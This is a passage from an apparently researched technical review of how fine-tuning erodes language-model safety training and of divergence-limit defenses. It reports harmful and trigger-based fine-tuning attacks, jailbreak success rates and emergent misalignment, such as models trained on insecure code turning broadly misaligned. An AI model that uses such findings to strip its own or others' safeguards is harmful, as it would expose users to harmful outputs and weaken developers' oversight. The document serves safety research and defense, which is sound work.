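The measured curves agree with these minimums in that the riskiest examples produce far more divergence than the safest. The curves do not show how far the divergence produced by training exceeded the minimum.

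The table shows that a slight loss of safety from random benign data could fit within a budget of 0.1 nats per answer, but a nearly complete loss could not. The nearly complete loss needs at least two or three nats on the harmful requests, and more if most of those requests started far below the average rate.

These minimums assume that the reported rates match the models' own probabilities. The 2023 results cannot be converted into minimums this way because those models always chose the most probable next token. Suppose a model has only two possible replies to a request, and the probability of the harmful one rises from 49% to 51%. A model that always chooses the more probable reply would switch to the harmful one, but the divergence is only 0.0008 nats. If the harmful reply had started at a probability of one in 10,000, reaching 51% would take at least 4 nats.

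### Plain requests and jailbreaks

Most of these experiments measured compliance with plainly worded harmful requests. This compliance and susceptibility to jailbreaks can each change without the other.

The trigger experiment on Llama and Gemma described earlier is one example. Qi and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-3.5 Turbo in the 2023 study. That model's harmful rate on plain requests rose only from 1.8% to 4.2%, but it was 63.3% when requests included the trigger.

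In the same study, fine-tuning on ten examples with no harmful content raised the rate of harmful responses from 0% to as much as 87.3% for GPT-3.5 and 72.1% for Llama 2. The test requests used the same special framing as the training examples, so these rates describe compliance under that framing. When Wang and colleagues trained three newer models on this type of data, the average harm score on their main benchmark stayed between 1.00 and 1.26.

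The clearest evidence on ordinary jailbreaks comes from training that made a model safer. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to only 1.5% of plain requests, but to 36.5% when an automated search added adversarial text and to 54.9% when the attacker could vary the sampling settings. Qi and colleagues then retrained it to recover after starting a harmful answer, using 256 examples mixed with ordinary instructions. The rate fell to 18.4% under the adversarial text attack and to 11.3% under the sampling attack. A few hundred examples had greatly changed the model's resistance to jailbreaks, although its rate on plain requests was already too low to fall much.

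The reverse could also happen, and the bound suggests it would take less divergence than raising compliance with plain requests. Raising compliance from 36.5% to 80% on jailbreak prompts requires at least 0.40 nats, while raising it from 1.5% to 80% on plain requests requires at least 2.9. Fine-tuning could therefore make a model much easier to jailbreak before testing with plain requests shows a problem.

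### Why safety training is so easy to undo

The most common explanation is that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. If so, fine-tuning that changes those tokens should undo it quickly, and safety training that also changes later tokens should last longer. The jump from 1.5% to 87.9% in six gradient steps fits the first prediction. The second holds only in part. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model whose safety training covered later tokens, and it lost less safety than the standard model when the data was benign. Harmful data still undid its safety training, though often to a lesser degree.

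Safety training is thin in this sense if it changes the model's predictions at only a few tokens, even if the divergence at those tokens is many nats. Not all safety training is thin. In *ShallowDefend*, the safety-trained model diverges sharply from the base model at the first token and stays different throughout the answer.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, describe how the reversal unfolds during training. Let S be the probability of a safe answer. If a single token decides whether the answer is safe, their formula for one small step of supervised training reduces to

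change in S = η × S × (1 − S) × (driving force + rebound force)

where η is the learning rate. The driving force is positive if the training data look more like the model's safe answers than its unsafe ones. The rebound force comes from the model's own probabilities and pushes against whichever kind of answer currently dominates. It is stronger when those answers are all alike. In the simplest version of the theory, a model whose refusals all begin with the same token faces ten times the rebound of one that spreads its refusals evenly over ten openings. Llama 2's refusals, nearly all of which open in one of two ways, would be easy to reverse on this account.

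The factor S × (1 − S) also means that rarity offers little protection, because each step multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by about the same amount as long as the two forces stay constant. In the six-step run, the odds grew 19-fold over the first two steps, 11-fold over the next two and 2.2-fold over the last two. If the early pace also held at lower probabilities, starting from one in a million instead of 1.5% would have added only about seven steps. The number of steps, like the number of nats, would grow with the logarithm of the rarity.

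The theory also predicts that a model will relearn safety faster than it first learned it, and Huang and colleagues found this in their experiments. Faster relearning is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning erases safety training. Zhang and colleagues found further evidence against it in a fine-tuned Llama 3. The model's internal activations still separated harmful from harmless requests, but it was more likely to comply with both.

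Rebound alone cannot explain the results for benign data. It should weaken refusals whatever the data, but fine-tuning on the safest 1,000 examples usually made models safer. The driving force can explain this, but only if someone can estimate it for a given dataset before training.

Another explanation is that benign and harmful training push a model in overlapping directions. If so, the benign examples with the most overlap should do the most damage, and Zhang and colleagues' ranking supports this. Wang and colleagues propose more specifically that the overlap is the switch from refusing to answering. Their results on four matched training sets fit this well, but some of their other results do not. Llama-3.1-8B initially refused only 2% of the requests in one benign dataset from earlier work, and training on it raised the harm score to 1.59. The model refused 8% of the requests in the data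 modeled on the 2023 examples, but training on that data left the score at 1.00.

The evidence from weights is weaker still. Wang and colleagues compared the weight changes from their benign data, which undid refusals, with those from two harmful datasets, and found cosine similarities of 0.30 and 0.14. Ordinary versions of the same benign examples did almost no damage, but their similarities were nearly as high, at 0.29 and 0.11. When the researchers kept only the 5% of weights where the two kinds of benign training differed most, the gap widened to 0.23 against 0.20 for the first harmful dataset and 0.13 against 0.04 for the second. Overlap across all weights therefore barely distinguishes training that undoes refusals from training that does not.

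Awasthi and colleagues' theory is the most general of these explanations. It predicts that training on a few examples must change outputs on other inputs whenever the gradients of the training examples overlap with those of the other inputs. The proof covers models trained with squared error, and the tests used linear and small nonlinear models, so applying the theory to language models is an extrapolation. The guaranteed change also shrinks as the training set grows. The main limitation is that the theory gives a minimum size for the change but not its direction, so it is equally consistent with the 1,000 Dolly examples that raised Llama 3's rate of harmful outputs from 13% to 91% and the 1,000 that lowered it to 2%.

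## What explicit divergence limits prevented in fine-tuning tests

Limits on divergence sharply reduced harmful answers in several fine-tuning tests. In one of the best results, a model trained on 100 harmful examples answered 4.6% of harmful requests with the limit, compared with 88.9% without it. The same limit worked much less well on newer models, and some limits also stopped the model from learning useful tasks.

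### Restraining the first five tokens

Qi and colleagues had found that harmful fine-tuning changes the opening tokens of an answer most, so they designed a training objective that holds those tokens back. It replaces the usual supervised loss at position t with

loss at position t = −(2/β_t) × ln σ(β_t × ln r_t)

Here r_t is the probability ratio for the token, σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and β_t sets the strength of the restraint at that position. The formula's gradient is the ordinary training gradient with each token's term multiplied by 2/(1 + r_t^β_t). This multiplier is 1 when the two models give the token the same probability, and it shrinks as the fine-tuned model makes the token more probable.

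Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become ten times as probable as it was originally, its training signal falls to 48% of the ordinary strength if it is the first token, 2% if it is one of the next four and 89% if it comes later. The signal never reaches zero, so the objective slows divergence without capping it. It also slows divergence only on the prompts and answers in the training data.

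The table shows averages over three runs with Llama-2-7B-Chat. Harm is the share of HEx-PHI requests that the model answered harmfully. The task score is accuracy for mathematics and text overlap with a reference answer for the other tasks.

| Training data | Harm before | Harm, ordinary training | Harm, restrained | Task score, ordinary | Task score, restrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 1.5% | 88.9% | 4.6% | – | – |
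| Harmful only with a trigger (tested with it) | 1.7% | 90.9% | 10.9% | – | – |
| Dialogue summaries | 1.5% | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 1.5% | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 1.5% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

By the two-outcome bound, reaching 88.9% takes at least 3.4 nats on these requests, while reaching 4.6% can take as little as 0.02.

The restraint accounts for the reduced harm on the harmful data, but not for all of the benign results. The restrained runs also used a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually over the first ten steps, and the ordinary runs in the table did not. Qi and colleagues tested the two changes separately. On dialogue summaries, the warm-up alone brought harm down to 3.8%, while the restraint alone left it at 23.1%. On database queries, either change was enough to keep harm low. On the harmful examples,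 the warm-up alone did not reduce harm (89.4%), and the restraint without the warm-up let it rise to 29.1%. The multiplier starts at 1, so the first few steps are almost unrestrained and can undo safety training before the restraint becomes strong enough to prevent it.

Two later papers tested the objective on newer models, with weaker results. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* used it to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,500 mathematics problems mixed with 500 harmful examples. The model then complied with 80.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, compared with 94.5% after unrestrained training. Its mathematics accuracy was 56.0%, no better than before training, while unrestrained training raised it to 81.7%. In *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025), a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model trained only on harmful data answered 64% of HEx-PHI requests harmfully with the restraint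 and 95% without it.

Both papers propose competing methods, so their authors had less reason to tune this one. Still, the objective only slightly restrains the model after the fifth token, so an answer can turn harmful later on.

### Holding on to the words of refusal

The method proposed in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, called PACT, restrains particular words instead of particular positions. It uses the 50 tokens described earlier as carrying the safety training, including "I", "cannot", "but" and "assistant". Training then minimizes

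supervised loss + 3 × KL(reference || fine-tuned), computed over those 50 tokens

The penalty gives more weight to tokens whose probability safety training increased more. The researchers compute the penalty at every position in the training answers, including the harmful answers.

This direction of KL restrains rare events less, but refusals are common in a safety-trained model. If refusal were a single choice with a probability near one, reducing that probability to 10% would produce a divergence of 2.3 nats.

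At each position in a harmful training answer, the reference model makes its prediction from a harmful request and the beginning of a harmful answer. A safety-trained model often continues such an answer harmfully, so staying close to the reference offers little protection. PACT therefore mixes in a second set of predictions, which the reference makes from the partial answer without the request. This second set gets more weight when the model being trained spreads its probability more evenly over the 50 tokens than the reference does without the request.

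The researchers added the components one at a time while training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to classify news articles, using data in which 10% of the examples were harmful. Before training, the model complied with 7% of HarmBench requests and classified 83.2% of articles correctly.

| Limit | Harmful answers | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 89.9% |
| KL over the whole vocabulary | 73.0% | 89.3% |
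| KL over the 50 tokens only | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| With weights on the 50 tokens | 51.5% | 89.2% |
| With the second set of reference predictions | 10.5% | 88.7% |
| With that correction fading later in the answer | 13.5% | 89.1% |

Changing the reference's input made by far the largest difference. Restricting the penalty to the 50 tokens barely helped until the researchers also weighted those tokens. None of the limits reduced accuracy by more than about 1.5 points, but news classification is an easy test because the answers are short.

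The full method gave mixed results when the task was mathematics. Harmful answers fell from 87.0% to zero for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from 86.0% to 14.5% for Gemma 2 9B, and from 94.5% to 29.5% for Qwen, which is still four times Qwen's original rate. Accuracy stayed within a point of unrestrained training or exceeded it. The classifier Llama Guard 3 labeled all these answers as harmful or not.

### Applying the penalty only to unsafe text

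*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* lets the limit follow the content of the training data. A safety classifier reads each training answer in growing pieces and estimates the probability s that the answer so far is safe. The loss for each token is then

s × supervised loss + (1 − s) × λ × KL(fine-tuned || reference)

This is ordinary fine-tuning on safe text, but on unsafe text the model learns almost nothing from the example and the penalty keeps it close to the reference. The researchers tested the method on Llama 3.2 1B with purely harmful data, and with a mixture of nine parts mathematics, one part harmful examples and one part safe examples.

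| Method | Harmful answers, harmful data only | Harmful answers, mixture | Mathematics accuracy, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95% | 26% | 35% |
| Restraint on the first five tokens | 64% | 55% | 8% |
| Dropping examples the classifier flags | 44% | 17% | 36% |
| KL penalty on unsafe text | 28% | 14% | 35% |

Discarding flagged examples achieved much of the improvement on its own, so the classifier contributes more here than the divergence limit. The penalty matters more when the classifier makes mistakes. With a classifier that missed more harmful examples, the safety score on a second benchmark fell by 23 points with filtering and by 4 with the penalty. In the mixture, the first-token restraint did worse than no restraint, perhaps because it also slowed learning from the safe examples.

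The paper also proves a bound on harm:

harm after training ≤ harm before + √(2 × KL) + the classifier's worst miss rate

KL here is the divergence over whole outputs, averaged over the prompts on which harm is measured. The bound is true but weak. At 0.1 nats, the middle term allows harm to rise by 45 percentage points. Pinsker's inequality limits the rise to half that for any fine-tuned model, without using the miss rate, so the theorem gives no guarantee specific to this method. Keeping the middle term below one percentage point would require a budget of 0.00005 nats, but the exact calculation shows that 0.08 nats is strict enough to keep the rise in a one-in-a-million behavior below that level.

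The divergence in the theorem also differs from the one in the loss. Training computes the penalty on the users' example text, and a small penalty there does not guarantee a small divergence on the model's own answers to harmful requests. The measured results are better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow harmful task can make it misbehave broadly, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained to write code with hidden security flaws may also express racist views when asked about unrelated topics.

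Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested a KL penalty as a defense against emergent misalignment. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 subtly harmful answers in each of four fields and computed the penalty on those same answers, with a coefficient of 0.1. They then asked 24 open-ended questions unrelated to the training data and counted the answers that a judge rated both coherent and misaligned. They also measured misbehavior within the field of training.

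| Training data | Unrelated questions, no penalty | Unrelated questions, KL penalty | Same field, no penalty | Same field, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The penalty cut misaligned answers to unrelated questions by 90 to 92%, even though training never computed it on such questions. Limiting divergence on one set of prompts can therefore reduce harm on others, but doesn't guarantee it. The drop may be partly because the model learned less overall, since misbehavior in the same field as the training data also fell by 31 to 62%. The remaining rates are well above the original model's 0.08%, and each comes from a single training run.

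Kaczér and colleagues next checked which useful tasks the penalty blocks. They wrote algebra exercises that swap the meanings of the symbols for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three swapped versions. With the penalty, accuracy was 0%, 1% and 0%, the same as without training. The penalty did no harm on exercises with the normal meanings.

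The penalty also did no harm on a more realistic unfamiliar task. Answering questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, rose from 0% to 41.6% with ordinary training and to 44.6% with the penalty. In a small RL test on grade-school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without a penalty and to 87.7% with one. The penalty seems to block tasks that contradict the model's confident predictions more than tasks that are just new.

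The complete failure on swapped symbols is worse than the loss formula predicts. If both terms of the loss are averages over tokens, a coefficient of 0.1 should still let the correct token's probability rise from one in 10,000 to about 89%. Either the code weights the penalty more heavily than the formula does, or training stopped far from the optimum. The same coefficient in another developer's setup might therefore block much less learning and provide less protection.

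Measurements of emergent misalignment are also less certain than they look in the table. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that scores for the same answers shift substantially with the judge and the threshold, and that the scores do not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately, but differences in answer length largely explained the apparent reversal. A tenfold reduction under one judge is still a large effect, though its exact size could change.

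### A penalty computed under another prompt format

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, used RL to make VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, safer. Before this training, the model gave unsafe responses to 15.4% of harmful test requests. They trained it with GRPO on 800 harmful and 200 harmless requests, with a KL penalty to the starting model (β = 0.04). Every training request came with a system prompt telling the model to refuse harmful requests, but the test used plain chat without that prompt.

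They compared GRPO with evolution strategies, a method that scores 30 randomly altered copies of the model at each step and moves the weights toward the copies that score better. One version also pulled the weights 0.5% of the way back toward their starting values at each step.

| Training | Unsafe responses in plain chat | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4% | 93.0% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 15.2% | 88.0% |
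| Evolution strategies | 13.8% | 91.5% |
| Evolution strategies with pull toward starting weights | 9.9% | 92.5% |

GRPO reached the highest reward during training but made no detectable difference in plain chat. The logged divergence stayed below about 0.0019 nats per token. Latif and colleagues argue that this figure does not limit how far harm in plain chat could have changed, because the trainer computed the divergence only with the safety prompt in place.

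For a small change u in the weights, the divergence under the training format is roughly ½uᵀFu, where the matrix F describes how strongly each direction of change affects answers to the training prompts. If a direction affects only plain-chat answers, F is zero along it, and the weights can move that way with almost no increase in the logged divergence.

This part of the paper is a mathematical argument, and the experiment did not show harm rising unnoticed. Unsafe responses stayed level, as they might in any model that had barely changed. The result on math problems is more suggestive, because the model solved 176 of 200 after GRPO instead of 186. A small divergence on safety prompts therefore did not prevent a change on a different kind of prompt. However, the drop is only borderline significant (p = 0.052), and in most of the newly failed problems the model gave no final answer.

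Even under the training format, the logged divergence could allow a rare behavior to become much more common. Responses averaged about 770 tokens, so 0.0019 nats per token comes to about 1.5 nats per response, enough for a one-in-a-million behavior to reach 14%. The logged figure is also inaccurate, because the trainer sampled tokens at a lower temperature than the one it used to compute the probabilities.

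Format can change the rate of harm without any fine-tuning. Latif and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with step-by-step reasoning switched off and on. Switching it on raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's rate of unsafe answers from 31.7% to 40.8%, and the rate also rose at the other three sizes. The starting probability q therefore depends on the format of a request as well as its wording.

The pull toward the starting weights, which does not depend on any prompts, lowered the unsafe rate by 3.8 points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.1) in a comparison of two evolution strategies runs that differed only in whether they used it. But each result comes from one training run, and the model that judged the test answers also supplied the training reward. The comparison with GRPO is even less controlled, because that run used different training prompts and a different number of samples.

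### Does RL's smaller divergence protect safety?

RL's Razor (ICLR 2026) found that RL on a model's own samples reaches the same skill on a new task as supervised fine-tuning, but with less divergence and less forgetting of earlier abilities. If models can forget to refuse harmful requests in the same way, RL might preserve refusal better.

This advantage would apply mainly to safety lost by accident. When the reward favors compliance, any model that earns it is far from the original on harmful requests. The GRPO experiments described earlier, in which a single prompt undid safety training, are consistent with this.

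The OLMo 3 models allow a rough check on ordinary RL, because their developers used no KL penalty and released a version after each stage of training. Latif and colleagues measured the models' unsafe answers on two sets of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate.

| Version | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after supervised training | 3.0% | 4.8% |
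| Instruct, after preference training | 5.3% | 8.9% |
| Instruct, after RL | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after supervised training | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after preference training | 12.2% | 18.2% |
| Think, after RL | 7.6% | 15.3% |
| RL directly on the base model, instruction following | 10.3% | 13.9% |
| RL directly on the base model, mathematics | 35.1% | 39.2% |
| RL directly on the base model, general tasks | 55.7% | 59.3% |

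RL after preference training changed the rates by less than five points and lowered three of the four, which is consistent with it leaving safety mostly intact. RL directly on the base model raised or lowered the rate substantially, depending on the task. These versions differ in their data as well as their training method, and the comparison includes no divergence measurements. A proper test would train one model to the same skill with each method, then compare how often the resulting models give harmful answers. Until then, it is reasonable to expect RL to weaken safety less when the task is unrelated to harm, but unwise to rely on it.

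### Choosing tokens, prompts and a reference

A divergence limit interferes less with the task when it is strongest on the opening tokens. Qi and colleagues repeated their experiment with the same strength β at every position. With β = 2, harm after training on harmful data was 0.5%, below the original 1.5%, but a model trained on mathematics scored 2.1%, far below its 25.5% before training. With β = 0.1, mathematics reached 39.4% and harm 86.2%. An intermediate β of 0.5 gave 34.8% and 7.2%, fairly close to the 37.4% and 4.6% achieved with a stronger limit on the opening tokens. Much of the benefit therefore came from a sensible overall strength, and the emphasis on early tokens improved both results slightly.

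The choice of prompts has a similar effect. Kaczér and colleagues compared the KL penalty with mixing in 5% ordinary, harmless examples on many subjects, selected because misaligned models assigned them much lower probability than the original model did. This reduced misaligned answers to unrelated questions to between 0.3% and 1.5%, lower than with the penalty. The model still learned the swapped-symbol algebra, at 33% to 38% accuracy, but it gave incoherent answers to 11% to 15% of the unrelated questions, compared with about 2% or less with the penalty. Training on harmless examples is not a divergence limit, but the result suggests that a developer should constrain the model on prompts where its behavior has to stay the same and not on the new task, which is nearly the opposite of computing a KL penalty only on the new task.

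The reference model has to behave safely on the inputs it is given during training. PACT's largest improvement came from changing the reference model's input, without changing the model itself. A limit on divergence from VibeThinker-3B would hold a model near VibeThinker-3B's unsafe rate of 15.4%, compared with 10.5% for the ordinary Qwen2.5-3B model on the same test.

All of these methods depend on the trainer keeping the limit in place. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can enforce it because it runs the training, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can train without it. Kaczér and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Soligo and others in which a KL penalty suppressed emergent misalignment, but a little further training without the penalty brought it back.
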